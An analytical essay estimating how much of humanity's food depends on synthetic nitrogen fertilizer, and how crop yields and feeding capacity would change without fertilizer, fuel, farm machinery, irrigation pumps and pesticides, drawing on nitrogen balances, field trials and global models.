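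Stewart, Dibb and colleagues (2005), in *The contribution of commercial fertilizer nutrients to food production*, combined long-term trials from the United States, England and the tropics, covering 362 seasons of crops. Fertilizer generally accounted for 40 to 60% of the yield in the United States and England, and often for more in the tropics. Stewart and colleagues concluded that a common rule of thumb, crediting fertilizer with at least 30 to 50% of crop yields, was reasonable and perhaps too low.

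These trials come closest to the nitrogen-only case, because the unfertilized plots have the same seed, machinery and weather as the fertilized plots beside them. If 30 to 50% of the harvest depends on fertilizer, and cropland supplies 85% of food protein, then fertilizer accounts for 26 to 43% of the protein. But this estimate includes the effects of phosphorus and potassium as well as nitrogen, and it assumes that all cropland responds as the trial fields did. Many African farmers use little fertilizer, so their harvests would fall little without it.

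Adding up the losses from withholding each nutrient would also be a mistake. A field might yield 2 tonnes of wheat with no fertilizer, 3 tonnes with nitrogen alone, 3 tonnes with phosphorus and potassium alone, and 8 tonnes with all three. Withholding nitrogen reduces the harvest by 5 of the 8 tonnes, or 63%, and so does withholding phosphorus and potassium. The two losses add up to 125% of the harvest because the grain that needs both is counted twice.

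Long-term trial plots are a poor guide to the first year of a fertilizer shortage. Researchers have withheld nitrogen from some of them for generations, so the soil has little nitrogen left, whereas a field that got urea last year still holds some. Trials that grow the same cereal every year also don't measure how much farmers could help by switching to beans or clover.

Even an unfertilized plot gets some industrial nitrogen. According to Smil, rain and dust brought 20 to 60 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year to parts of northwestern Europe, eastern North America and East Asia in the 1990s. Much of it came from engines, power stations and farms. The highest amounts matched what North American farmers typically spread on spring wheat.

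Other writers have quoted results like these loosely. Erisman and colleagues cited Stewart and colleagues as an independent analysis showing that nitrogen fertilizer caused 30 to 50% of the *increase* in yields, but the rule of thumb is about the whole yield and all commercial fertilizer. If a field's yield doubled from 2 to 4 tonnes and fertilizer caused 40% of the increase, fertilizer would account for 0.8 tonnes, or only 20% of the yield. The farming magazine Top Crop Manager applied the results too broadly, crediting commercial fertilizer with 40 to 60% of the world's food production. That matches the range for the American and English trial plots, but the world's food also includes fish, grazing animals and crops from fields that get hardly any fertilizer.

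### The balance in the 2020s

Smil's balance is about thirty years old, and farmers now use much more fertilizer. The FAO's figure for 2024 was 115 million tonnes of nitrogen, compared with 78 million in the table above. Other sources of nitrogen have grown too, so the synthetic share has risen less than the tonnage.

Liu, You and colleagues, in *A high-resolution assessment on global nitrogen flows in cropland*, built a separate account for the year 2000 from a map with cells about nine kilometers across at the equator. They estimated that 137 million tonnes of nitrogen reached cropland, a fifth less than Smil's estimate. They also found more nitrogen leaving the fields than entering them, whereas Smil thought the world's farmland was gaining it. But mineral fertilizer supplied almost half of the input in their account, as it did in Smil's, so that share seems more reliable than the tonnages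 used to calculate it.

Einarsson used FAO statistics up to 2020 and found that since about 1980, synthetic fertilizer has supplied more than half of the nitrogen added to cropland. That conflicts with Smil's figure of 46% for the mid-1990s, perhaps partly because they counted different inputs. Smil's table includes about 14 million tonnes of nitrogen in crop residues, which mostly go back into the field where they grew. Leaving them out raises the synthetic share to 50%.

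A rough update assumes that synthetic fertilizer now supplies 50 to 60% of the nitrogen reaching cropland and that cropland still supplies 85% of food protein. Synthetic nitrogen would then account for 43 to 51% of food protein, equivalent to the diets of 3.5 to 4.2 billion people. "Half of humanity" was a generous rounding of the nitrogen balance in the 1990s, but it is a fair summary today, provided that people understand it as a statement about where protein comes from.

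### How 40% of protein became half of humanity

Smil's estimate rose slightly between 1997 and 1999. In 1997 he credited the Haber-Bosch process with a third of the world's protein and at least two billion lives. In a July 1999 essay for *Nature*, *Detonator of the population explosion*, he wrote that almost two-fifths of the world's population "would not be here" without synthetic ammonia (Smil 1999). The line under the headline was stronger: "nearly half the world would go hungry". In his lecture that November, the figure was about 40% of 6 billion people.

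Erisman and colleagues estimated that nitrogen fertilizer supported 48% of the world's population in 2008, which they rounded to "around half of humanity". They also estimated that it had supported about 4 billion people born since 1908, or 42% of all births since then. Many of those people had died by 2008, so the 4 billion is not a count of people alive at one time.

Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) brought the claim to a much wider audience. The article describes published estimates as converging on 40 to 50% of the population, then uses "around half", or about 4 billion people alive today. Its chart shows the results of Erisman and colleagues, and it cites Smil as agreeing with them.

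Our World in Data warns that it is hard to separate the effect of fertilizer from those of breeding, irrigation and machinery, and adds in a note that people in rich countries may depend on fertilizer less than the average for their basic needs. People who repeat that half of humanity depends on fertilizer usually omit these warnings and overlook the distinction between protein and people. They may also think that several independent studies agree, when most of them trace back to Smil.

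### What the figure measures

All these calculations produce an attributed share, which is the share of people whose food is credited to an input such as synthetic nitrogen. For this to equal the share of people who would die without that input, every person would have to live entirely on one source of nitrogen, nobody could share food, and farmers could change nothing.

The average protein supply in 2020 was 85 grams per person per day, according to Einarsson. If half disappeared and people shared the rest equally, each would have about 42 grams, roughly the safe intake for an adult who weighs 50 kilograms. Many people weigh more, and households waste some food. Still, equal sharing would prevent most of the deaths implied by taking "half" literally. Smil doubted that people would ever share so evenly, and thought that even if they did, factories would have to supply at least a third of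 the nitrogen in the harvest.

Famine victims are usually short of calories as well as protein. Sugar and vegetable oil, two large sources of calories, contain almost no nitrogen, so they barely appear in a nitrogen balance, even though sugar beet and oil crops need nitrogen to grow.

Some versions of the claim are about how history would have gone without synthetic nitrogen, which makes them even harder to use. Smil's two-fifths "would not be here" partly because their parents or grandparents would have had fewer children who survived. Our World in Data likewise refers to people who would have died early or never been born. If synthetic nitrogen had never existed, population would have grown more slowly, and people might have found another source. Chemists already had two other processes before 1913: a German one that made a nitrogen compound from lime, coke and nitrogen, and a Norwegian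 one that used electric sparks. Both needed far more energy than Haber's. If the ammonia plants stopped now, the people already alive would need food before anyone could rebuild an industry.

The global average also doesn't show who would go hungry. A tonne of urea on Danish barley for pigs counts the same in the balance as a tonne on Egyptian wheat for bread. If both disappeared, Danes could eat less pork, but Egyptians would have to find more wheat to import in a year when every country's harvest was short. Even in the 1990s, Egypt had only 0.05 hectares of farmland per person and already imported much of its food.

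## How many people could be fed without synthetic nitrogen

If every ammonia plant closed and everything else kept running, the world's farms could probably still feed at least 5 billion people, and possibly everyone. Synthetic nitrogen accounts for about half the protein people eat, but harvests would fall by less than half at first, and people could eat much of the grain that now goes to animals and fuel. The number of people who went hungry would depend mainly on how much of that grain reached those who needed it.

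### Why half the nitrogen is worth less than half the harvest

Crops respond less to each further kilogram of nitrogen. Suppose a field's yield, in tonnes per hectare, follows this curve:

yield = 8 × (1 − e^(−0.01 × N))

Here N is the nitrogen from all sources, in kilograms per hectare. A field that gets 100 kilograms from manure, legumes and rain and another 100 from fertilizer yields 6.9 tonnes. Without the fertilizer it yields 5.1 tonnes, a drop of 27%. A nitrogen balance would attribute half of the crop to fertilizer because it counts every kilogram equally. The yield falls by less than half because the last 100 kilograms add less than the first 100.

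A partial shortage would do much less damage. On the same curve, a farmer who could still buy 50 kilograms would harvest 6.2 tonnes, only 10% less than before. In the gradual case, the first cuts in fertilizer might therefore reduce harvests only slightly if the remaining fertilizer went to the fields that needed it most, but in practice it would go to the farmers who could pay for it.

Fields that get most of their nitrogen from fertilizer would lose far more than 27%. Wheat at Broadbalk, which has few other sources of nitrogen, yields a little over a third as much without fertilizer. Grain grown with too little nitrogen also contains less protein, so the world's protein supply would fall further than the tonnage of its harvest.

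Asia has the most fertilizer to spare. Liu and colleagues estimated that crops there took up only 49% of the nitrogen that reached fields in 2000, compared with more than 70% in Europe and the Americas. Much of the rest escaped from flooded rice fields. Chinese farmers could therefore have used much less fertilizer without greatly reducing their harvests, but having none would still have been a disaster.

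### Nitrogen left in the soil

Some fertilizer nitrogen stays in the soil for decades. In 1982, researchers spread a single dose of nitrogen-15 fertilizer on French plots of sugar beet and wheat, and Sebilo and colleagues (2013) traced where it went. Crops took up 61 to 65% of it over 30 years. After more than 25 years, 12 to 15% was still in the soil's organic matter, and 8 to 12% had leaked toward the groundwater.

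One year's fertilizer leaves too little nitrogen in the soil to help later crops much, but the leftovers accumulate over decades. Suppose a third of each year's fertilizer nitrogen enters the soil's organic matter, and microbes then release 3.5% of the stored nitrogen each year. About 14% of a dose would be left after 25 years, in line with the French result. A field that had received 100 kilograms a year for 50 years would hold about 780 kilograms of old fertilizer nitrogen. In the first year without fertilizer it would release about 27 kilograms, and after ten years it would still release about 19, though crops would take up only part of this.

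Some fields also hold nitrate that last year's crop didn't use, but rain washes most of it out within a season or two. So yields would probably fall steeply over the first few seasons and then slowly for decades.

Soils in some places can supply much less nitrogen. Liu and colleagues estimated that nitrogen was building up in northern China and India, where farmers applied a lot of fertilizer, but declining in southern China, Southeast Asia and parts of Iowa and Illinois, where heavy harvests or heavy rain removed more than farmers put back. Illinois corn growers may therefore have a smaller reserve in their soil than one would expect from the amount of fertilizer they buy.

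### Where the world's crop calories go

Farmers grow far more calories than people eat. The climate research group Project Drawdown, in *We could feed 14.5 billion with today's cropland. Why aren't we?*, traced what happened to the world's crops in 2020. The table converts the shares into people, taking the whole harvest as enough for 14.5 billion:

| Use of crop calories in 2020 | Share | Enough for |
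|---|---|---|
| Eaten directly | 45% | 6.5 billion people |
| Fed to animals | 40% | 5.8 billion |
| Made into fuel and other non-food products | 15% | 2.2 billion |

Animals ate 40% of the calories that farmers grew and turned them into meat, milk and eggs worth only 5%. People therefore got about half of the calories grown, along with some food from grazing land and the sea. The gap widened between 2010 and 2020, when crop production rose by 24% but the calories available as food rose by only 17%, partly because farmers fed 31% more to animals.

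Some animal foods take much more feed to produce than others. According to Project Drawdown, a calorie of milk takes 2.5 calories of feed, a calorie of eggs takes 4.5, chicken and pork take 8 to 10, and beef takes 33. If richer countries cut beef to about one small steak per person each week and ate chicken instead, the feed they saved would supply enough calories for 850 million people. Replacing that beef with lentils rather than chicken would raise the number to 1.2 billion.

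People also throw away or overeat part of the food that reaches them. Project Drawdown puts food waste at about a third of all food produced. *Energetic closure of the spatially resolved global food system* (2024) covers only the calories available for people to eat, and estimates that people didn't metabolize about 20% of them in 2019, up from 10% in 1990. By that estimate, about 10 of every 100 crop calories become food that nobody metabolizes. Households couldn't save all of it, since some food spoils even when people are careful.

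The food supply has a larger margin for protein than for calories. Einarsson estimates that livestock eat about three-quarters of the nitrogen in cropland harvests, because feed includes protein-rich crops such as soybeans. Some of that nitrogen is in alfalfa and other fodder that people can't digest. Still, if people ate the soybeans themselves, they would probably run short of calories before protein.

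### How much lost harvest the slack could replace

The budget gives a rough estimate of how large a crop loss people could absorb. Suppose every crop and every use of crops shrinks by the same proportion, and the aim is to restore people's food to its current level of 50 calories for every 100 calories now grown.

| Harvest lost | Food left if nobody redirects anything | What it would take to restore today's supply |
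|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 of 50 | Most of the crops for fuel and other non-food uses |
| 33% | 33 of 50 | All of those crops and about 30% of the remaining feed |
| 40% | 30 of 50 | All of those crops and about half of the remaining feed |
| 50% | 25 of 50 | All of those crops and all of the feed |

The remaining food would feed 25% more people if nobody wasted food or overate, but halving the waste is a more reasonable hope. The estimates also omit the one-time supply of meat from animals that farmers would slaughter because they couldn't feed them.

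Fuel crops are probably the easiest to redirect. A government can suspend its biofuel mandate in a day, and people can eat corn, cane sugar and vegetable oil. Feed is harder to redirect, because farmers would have to give up their herds and customers their meat. Project Drawdown itself calls it foolish to think that people would eat everything that now goes to feed and fuel. Such a diet would be poor and lack some micronutrients, but most people would eat it for a year or two rather than starve.

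The bigger difficulty is where the crops that could be diverted from feed and fuel are grown. Americans directly eat only 23% of the crop calories their farmers grow, while Indians eat 84% of theirs. If Indian yields fell by a third, India could divert very little of its own crop and would have to import grain that American ranchers and ethanol producers also wanted. If only synthetic nitrogen were lost, ships would still be running, so the obstacle would be money or export bans.

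### Legumes, manure, sewage and new fields

Farmers could replace some of the missing nitrogen, though most of the substitutes cost food, time or both.

**Legumes.** Planting more beans and clover would leave less land for grain. In the doctoral thesis *Can the availability of mineral nutrient be an obstacle...*, Barbieri (2018) mapped what the world's farmers would plant if they all used today's organic crop rotations. They would plant 25% more land with beans and other pulses, 62% more with temporary fodder such as clover, and 31% less with the main cereals. This change and lower organic yields would together reduce the energy in the harvest by 27%, not counting losses from any further shortage of nitrogen.

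*Sevenfold variation in global feeding capacity depends on diets, land use and nitrogen management* (Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui, 2023) considered an increase in the nitrogen that legumes add, from 70 to 100 million tonnes a year. The extra 30 million tonnes is about a quarter of the 115 million tonnes of fertilizer nitrogen that farmers used in 2024. To add that much, farmers would have to sow legumes on all fallow land, mix them into pastures and plow more of them in as green manure. They would also need a great deal of clover and bean seed, which takes seasons to multiply.

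Manure only recycles nitrogen from feed, so farmers would have less of it as harvests shrank. Animals on pasture are more useful, because they eat grass on land that can't grow crops, and farmers can move their manure to cropland. This conflicts with the plan to eat the animals' feed. Killing pigs and chickens would free grain, and the fields would lose little nitrogen, but killing the grazing herds would remove a source of it. In Barbieri's model, a world without livestock or synthetic nitrogen had 38% less food than one that kept animals.

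**Human waste.** People excrete nearly all the nitrogen they eat. If 8.3 billion people each ate 70 grams of protein a day, they would excrete about 34 million tonnes of nitrogen a year. But Barbieri estimated that existing collection and treatment systems could supply only 2.3 million tonnes, enough to raise crop production by 7%. Collecting much more would require new sewers and treatment plants, or carts and very careful handling, because untreated waste spreads disease.

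**New cropland.** Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui tested converting 100 million hectares of grassland to cropland and found that it did little for a world without synthetic nitrogen, because the shortage was of nitrogen rather than land. New fields could still delay the shortage, because the soil would release some of its stored nitrogen in the first few years, as the American prairies did.

### Models of a world without synthetic nitrogen

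Several groups have modeled a fully organic world, which is the closest researchers have come to modeling the loss of synthetic nitrogen alone. These models also exclude synthetic pesticides, because organic farmers give those up too. They usually describe a world where farmers have already changed their crop rotations and herds.

In one of the most hopeful results, Adrian Muller and colleagues found in 2017 that organic farming could feed the population expected in 2050 without using more land than conventional farming would, if people cut food waste and stopped growing animal feed on cropland. They acknowledged that supplying enough nitrogen would be challenging. Barbieri objects that such estimates use yields from today's organic farms, which often get manure and other nutrients from conventional neighbors. Those conventional sources would disappear if all farming became organic. In *Nitrogen*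 (2021), INRAE, France's agricultural research institute, put organic farming at less than 2% of world farming.

Barbieri therefore made yields depend on nitrogen. He divided the world's farmland into cells about ten kilometers across and tracked the nitrogen entering and leaving each one, for 61 crops and five kinds of livestock. Each crop's yield rose linearly with its nitrogen supply until it reached the highest yield organic farming could achieve in that cell. A program then chose the livestock for each cell to produce the most food, taking into account the manure the animals supplied and the grain they ate.

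World food production fell by 37%, which left it 34% below what people consumed. The final version, published in 2021 as *Global option space for organic agriculture is delimited by nitrogen availability*, put the drop in production at 36%. Farmers were short of 36 million tonnes of nitrogen, an average of about 30 kilograms per hectare. If people ate 2,200 calories a day and wasted less, the gap between supply and demand narrowed to 21%. Recycling sewage narrowed it to 16%.

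Even the 37% drop depends on a drastic reorganization of farming. In the model, pigs and poultry fell by 94%, while dairy animals became more common and moved closer to crops. The share of crops used as feed in competition with human food fell from 40% to 11%. When Barbieri left the animals where they are now, the model had no solution, because the animals needed more feed than the world's cropland could grow.

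In other ways the model is too pessimistic for the nitrogen-only case. Farmers could still buy pesticides and truck manure farther than ten kilometers. Moving the surplus nitrogen that Barbieri found in grazing regions could raise food production by about 8%. He also noted that a straight line may underestimate yields when crops get little nitrogen, as the curve above illustrates. His crop data date from around 2000, and better seed and management have since raised yields in many places.

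Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui used a much simpler model that treats the world as one farm. They measured food as protein and assumed that trade would even out regional shortages. They found that the world could feed about 5 billion people without synthetic nitrogen, given today's diets and farming efficiency. If farmers also added more legumes, recycled more waste and fed no crops to animals, it could feed up to 7.4 billion.

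Wasting less nitrogen brought the largest improvement. Crops now take up 44% of the nitrogen that reaches cropland. If they took up 70%, and farmers recovered 80% of the manure nitrogen they could spread on crops instead of 35%, the world could feed 7.5 billion people on today's diets. With more legumes, more recycling and no crops grown for feed, it could feed 13.9 billion. If farmers this efficient kept no animals, the number would fall to 6.6 billion, because manure would no longer carry nitrogen from pasture to crops.

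The two models can be compared by converting Barbieri's percentages into numbers of people. He used the 2015 world population, about 7.4 billion, so a 34% gap means enough food for 4.9 billion.

| Conditions without synthetic nitrogen | People fed |
|---|---|
| Barbieri: today's consumption, livestock reorganized | 4.9 billion |
| Barbieri: smaller diets and less waste as well | 5.8 billion |
| Barbieri: sewage recycled as well | 6.2 billion |
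| Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui: today's diets and efficiency | About 5 billion |
| Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui: today's efficiency, no crops for feed, more legumes and recycling | 7.4 billion |
| Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui: high efficiency, today's diets | 7.5 billion |
| Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui: high efficiency, no crops for feed, more legumes and recycling | 13.9 billion |

The two estimates near 5 billion agree partly by chance, because Barbieri's already assumes that most pigs are gone. Today's nitrogen efficiency is probably too low an assumption. Farmers waste nitrogen because it is cheap, and crops took up a larger share of it in the 1960s, when farmers used much less, so scarcity would bring some improvement automatically. But only the best-performing countries approach 70% efficiency, and Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui themselves call that level very ambitious.

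Newer work looks more closely at single countries. INRAE's *Large-scale organic agriculture* (2026) describes simulations for France. It lists nitrogen among the barriers even to the EU's much smaller goal of farming 25% of its land organically by 2030.

### Could diet and recycling feed everyone?

People who think the world could manage without synthetic nitrogen usually start from the waste in the present food system. Resilience's *The nitrogen challenge for organic agriculture* (2021) points out that many people starve today despite a huge increase in harvests, and argues that who gets to eat depends much more on power than on production. The calorie budget supports the first point. The world grows enough food for 14.5 billion people, yet some of its 8.3 billion go hungry, so today's hunger is not caused by too little production.

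But the same fact is a reason to doubt that the spare grain would reach the hungry. If the owners of grain don't share it in a year of plenty, they are unlikely to share it when it costs three times as much. Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui warn that producing less meat would probably widen the gap between rich and poor consumers, since the rich would buy the remaining meat.

Smil made a stronger objection, that food would run short without synthetic nitrogen even if it were shared equally. He calculated that if everyone accepted a frugal but adequate diet and the world divided its food equally, the harvest of the late 1990s could have been about 10% smaller. People in rich countries would have had to eat less meat, and hundreds of millions of people would have gone back to cereals and legumes. Synthetic ammonia would still have had to supply at least a third of the nitrogen in the harvest. He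 thought even this required "an unprecedented degree of sharing and restraint".

A third of the harvest's nitrogen was about 28 million tonnes. At the uptake rates of the time, farmers would have had to spread nearly 60 million tonnes to get that much into their crops. They used 78 million, so by this reckoning perfect equality would have saved only about a quarter of the fertilizer.

Smil's minimum is high because his frugal diet is still fairly generous. It cuts the harvest by 10%, which leaves most of the animal feed in place. In Barbieri's reorganized world, where people eat and waste less and there are hardly any pigs, feeding everyone would take only about 12 kilograms of additional nitrogen per hectare. That is about 14 million tonnes, an eighth of what farmers use now, assuming that each field got exactly what it needed. Both results still require some synthetic nitrogen. According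 to INRAE's account of the 2021 version, at least 60% of cropland could be organic with every reform in place, but the rest would still use synthetic fertilizer.

The other objection is that the change would take time, and this is probably the more serious one if the cutoff is sudden. A cow has about one calf a year, so rebuilding grazing herds takes many years. Farmers would have to learn rotations that their grandparents abandoned, on land where the barns and fences are gone. The world might reach the high-efficiency figures after decades of work, which would be too late for people who need food in the first winter.

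### A range of people fed

In the first year without synthetic nitrogen, the livestock would still be there and the soil would still hold some nitrogen from earlier years. Judging by the field trials, yields would eventually fall by 30 to 50%. If the nitrogen left in the soil made up for a third of that loss at first, the first harvest would be 20 to 33% smaller. If every use of crops shrank equally, that harvest would feed 5.6 to 6.6 billion of today's 8.3 billion people on their present diets. There would be enough for everyone if fuel crops and up to about 30% of the remaining feed went to people instead.

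The later figures come from the two models:

| | Crops divided among uses as they are now | Feed and fuel crops redirected, less waste |
|---|---|---|
| First harvest without synthetic nitrogen | 5.6–6.6 billion | Everyone |
| After several years | About 5 billion | 6–7.5 billion |

Farmers could raise the last figure above today's population by wasting much less nitrogen, but it would be reckless to count on that within a decade.

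Without synthetic nitrogen, food for about 3.3 billion people would eventually be missing if everyone kept using their crops as they do now. That is close to the nitrogen-balance estimate that fertilizer supplies the protein of 3.5 to 4.2 billion, so "half of humanity" is only a moderate exaggeration in this case. The 3.3 billion figure is not an estimate of deaths, which would depend on how people shared the remaining food.

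## What crops would yield without fuel, machines, irrigation pumps and pesticides

In the total-loss case, farmers lose diesel, electric pumps, pesticides, factory-bred seed and mined fertilizer as well as synthetic nitrogen. Once stocks ran out, the world's fields would probably yield 40 to 60% less than now, compared with 30 to 50% less without fertilizer alone. The difference is fairly small because a crop already short of nitrogen has less yield left to lose. The 40 to 60% estimate depends on people replacing the machines with animals and hand labor. They might not manage this in the first few years, and much of the crop would then go unsown or rot in the field.

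### A regression on the world's farmland

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed estimate. It estimates what corn, rice, soybeans and wheat would yield if a solar storm, a cyberattack, a pandemic or nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere shut down the world's power grids. These four crops supply 57% of the calories and 61% of the protein in people's diets.

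Their data came from maps that divide the world into cells about nine kilometers across at the equator. For each cell they had the crop's yield around 2010, the nitrogen farmers applied as fertilizer and manure, the amounts of 20 pesticides, the irrigated share of the land, and whether farmers used machines. They also had classes for temperature, moisture and soil. They left out cells with less than 100 hectares of a crop, which removed about half the cells but only 2 to 3% of the harvest. Then they fitted this formula to each crop:

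ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁ · nitrogen + b₂ · pesticides + b₃ · irrigation + b₄ · machines + climate and soil terms

Because the left side is a logarithm, each input multiplies the yield. In the soybean formula, for example, machines multiply it by about 1.56, so removing them lowers the yield by 36%.

Moersdorf and colleagues fitted the formulas to 80% of the cells and tested them on the rest. On a measure of fit called McFadden's ρ², where zero means the inputs explain nothing, the formulas scored from 0.32 for soybeans to 0.47 for corn. They consider these good scores, but much of the difference between places remains unexplained.

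The loss estimates cover two phases. In the first year, farmers still have diesel, because the world keeps about 147 million tonnes in storage and farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Leftover stocks provide about 12% of the usual nitrogen fertilizer and 10% of the pesticides. Pumps that need electricity or fuel stop at once, and people slaughter most of their livestock for food. From the second year on, there are no machines, pesticides or synthetic fertilizers. The only nitrogen counted is about 8 kilograms per hectare, from the manure of one working animal for every five hectares.

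| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

North America and Oceania would lose the most, about 30% of their yields in the first year and 48% after that. Europe and South America would lose about 25% and then 44%, and some areas, including parts of Central Europe, could lose 75%. Africa would lose about 26% on average across both periods, but most African countries would lose little because their farmers use few of these inputs today.

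### Comparing places instead of years

The regression compares different places, but the question is what would happen to one place if its supplies stopped. A village in Malawi that farms without tractors has hoes, suitable seed and people who know how to use both. An Iowa farm that lost its tractors would have none of these, so it could do much worse than the comparison implies. But places with tractors also tend to have better roads, more credit and more agricultural advisers. The regression's estimate for tractors includes some of the effect of these advantages, so it overstates the loss.

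No world map of farm machinery was available, so Moersdorf and colleagues inferred its use from how farmers till the soil. Where the main tillage method in a grid cell needed heavy equipment, they assumed that farmers also sowed and harvested by machine. They had no suitable data on crop varieties, seed supplies, farmers' skills, or the health of draft animals. They expect most of the missing factors to make yield losses worse, so they think their estimate of the losses is probably too low.

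One step in the calculation, by contrast, can exaggerate losses. It compares the yield that the formula predicts after the catastrophe with the yield that farmers actually got in 2010, and counts any increase as zero. Suppose the formula predicts 5 tonnes for each of two fields that actually yield 6 and 4. Even if neither field lost any inputs, the method would record a 1-tonne loss on the first and no gain on the second, for a total loss of 10% of their combined harvest. The formula's errors also tend to hide losses in places with low yields, which may explain part of Africa's apparent resilience.

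The rice figure is the least reliable. According to the formula, rice yields rise by more than 10% when farmers stop using pesticides, which Moersdorf and colleagues find surprising. Farmers spray most where pests are worst, so comparing places that use more and less pesticide can make pesticides look useless. Without that supposed gain, the later loss for rice could be around 41% instead of 35%. Moersdorf and colleagues also give two different figures for the effect of nitrogen on rice, 45% and 18%.

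A separate group, Ahvo, Heino and colleagues (2023), found broadly similar results for smaller cuts in *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas*. They grouped the land growing each of 12 crops into 25 climate types and trained a machine-learning model to predict yields from fertilizer, pesticides, machinery and soil. In the model, halving all purchased inputs reduced world production of corn by 26% and wheat by about 20%, and cutting them by 75% reduced corn by nearly 40%. They didn't model a complete loss of inputs, and they assumed irrigation continued.

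Among exporters, the Ahvo model estimates that halving inputs would cut France's wheat harvest by 39%, the United States' corn harvest by 34% and Australia's wheat harvest by only 1%. Like the regression, the model compares different places, so it has the same weakness.

### Pre-industrial yields

Historical yields suggest a larger loss. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, by Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, estimates that pre-industrial yields were about 60% below today's. The estimate is based on Japanese rice yields in 1870, which were about 40% below the world average in 2000, and American wheat yields in 1860, which were about 70% below it, with an allowance for progress since 2000.

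Two crops in two countries are weak evidence for the whole world, especially since Americans in 1860 had plenty of land and little reason to farm it intensively. Cole and colleagues suggest that people today could exceed the old yields, partly because they understand plant nutrients better, can compost human waste more safely and have ways of controlling pests without chemicals. They say yields could also be lower because few people know how to farm by hand, the tools don't exist yet, and some land that now depends on pumps would be infertile.

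The two approaches differ most for Europe. Cole and colleagues estimate, based on wheat, that European productivity is seven times its pre-industrial level, so returning to old yields would cut output by 86%. The regression gives a loss of 44%. At Broadbalk, the long-running English trial, wheat without added nitrogen yields about 65% less even with tractors and weedkillers, which suggests that 44% is too low for European wheat in the long run.

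### Diesel and draft animals

American history shows that tractors save labor more than they raise yields. US wheat yields per acre look roughly flat from 1860 to the 1940s, when tractors were replacing horses, according to Broadstreet's blog post *The Political Economy Effects Agricultural Innovation*. A field plowed by oxen can therefore produce about as much as one plowed by a tractor, if there are enough animals and people to work it on time.

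The number of animals needed depends on how much land each can work. A typical figure before industry was 7.4 hectares per animal. Moersdorf and colleagues used 5, because nobody bred modern cattle for pulling. The American record supports the lower figure: around 1915, 26 million horses and mules worked roughly 130 million hectares of harvested crops, or 5 hectares each. For the world's 1.6 billion hectares of cropland:

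1.6 billion ÷ 7.4 = 216 million animals
1.6 billion ÷ 5 = 320 million animals

Horses couldn't fill that need. The United States has perhaps 7 million, many of them too small for heavy work. A mare carries a foal for 11 months, and the foal can't do much farm work until it is about three. Even if the number of horses grew by 13% a year, which would require most mares to breed regularly, it would take about 11 years to get back to 26 million.

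The world has about 1.4 billion cattle, more than four times the 320 million needed, and cows can pull as well as steers. A grown animal can learn to pull a plow in a few weeks or months if someone knows how to train it. But 320 million animals working in pairs would need 160 million yokes and plows. Cole and colleagues suggest making plows from scrap iron or wood, and expect that animal-drawn harvesting machines would take several years to appear.

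Feeding the animals would be easier. A working ox eats roughly 4 tonnes of dry fodder a year, or 0.8 tonnes for each of the 5 hectares it works. A hectare that yields 2 tonnes of grain also leaves at least 2 tonnes of straw, so oxen could live mostly on straw, which people can't eat, with better feed during the plowing season.

Hungry people might eat the oxen they need for plowing. According to Unenumerated's *malthus and capital* (2010), a blog post about life before industry, people were very likely to eat their draft animals in a hard year, even though this was as unwise as eating their seed corn. The world could slaughter three-quarters of its cattle and still have enough to plow with, but a district that had run out of grain would have trouble sparing the rest.

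Harvesting would probably be a worse bottleneck than plowing. A pair of oxen plows about 0.4 hectares a day, so it can cover its 10 hectares in 25 days. But a person with a sickle cuts only about 0.1 hectares of wheat a day, and ripe grain starts to fall or spoil within two or three weeks. Kansas harvests nearly 3 million hectares of wheat in a good year. Cutting that in 15 days with sickles would take 2 million people, in a state of 3 million. With good scythes, which few Kansans own, each person could cut about 0.6 hectares a day, so 330,000 people would be enough, but others would have to bind the wheat into sheaves and thresh it.

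The first year's diesel matters so much because it would give people a year to make tools and train animals. But Moersdorf and colleagues' estimate leaves little diesel for trucks and assumes that people control the storage tanks. If machines had taken the tanks, or if fuel stopped just before harvest, farmers could lose a fully grown crop.

Farmers could also grow some fuel. Farming uses 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, or about 70 kilograms per hectare of cropland. A hectare of rapeseed now yields a bit under a tonne of oil, which many older diesel engines can burn, though it would damage many newer ones. About 8% of cropland could fuel the rest, or 16% if yields halved, compared with the quarter that Americans once used to feed their horses. Farmers could do this only until machine parts wore out.

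### Irrigation pumps

Irrigated land makes up about 20% of the world's cultivated land and produces 40% of the world's food, according to Moersdorf and colleagues. The average irrigated hectare therefore produces 2.7 times as much food as the average rain-fed one. Without powered pumps, land that relies on wells would mostly lose its irrigation, while land that gets river water through sloping canals would keep it.

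If pumps supply 40% of irrigated land, roughly the share that uses groundwater, that land grows 16% of the world's food. Without the pumps, the world would lose about 10% of its food if yields there fell to the rain-fed average, and all 16% if the crops failed completely. The true figure is probably closer to 16%, because many farmers irrigate land that gets too little rain to grow much otherwise.

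Without powered pumps, people and animals could lift enough water to irrigate fields from a ditch, but not from a deep well. A hectare of wheat in a dry region might need 4,000 cubic meters of water. Lifting that much by 50 meters takes about 545 kilowatt-hours, even with no energy losses. A person can do about 0.6 kilowatt-hours of work in a day, so watering one hectare would take about 900 days of labor. Lifting the same water 2 meters from a canal would take about 36 days.

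Without electricity or fuel for pumps, irrigated crops start losing yield in the next dry spell, whereas soil can supply some nutrients for years without fertilizer. This is part of the reason that corn yields in the regression fall by 30% in the first year, even though tractors are still running. Irrigation affects corn yields more than any other input, accounting for up to 40% of the yield.

### Weeds, insects and disease

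Losing weedkillers would be worse than losing insecticides or fungicides, but people could replace more of what weedkillers do by hand. *Crop losses to pests* (Oerke, 2005) estimates that with no control of any kind, weeds would have taken about 34% of the potential harvest of six major crops in 2001–03, animal pests 18% and diseases 16%. Existing control measures prevented 68% of the loss from weeds, but only 39% of the loss from animal pests and 32% of the loss from diseases.

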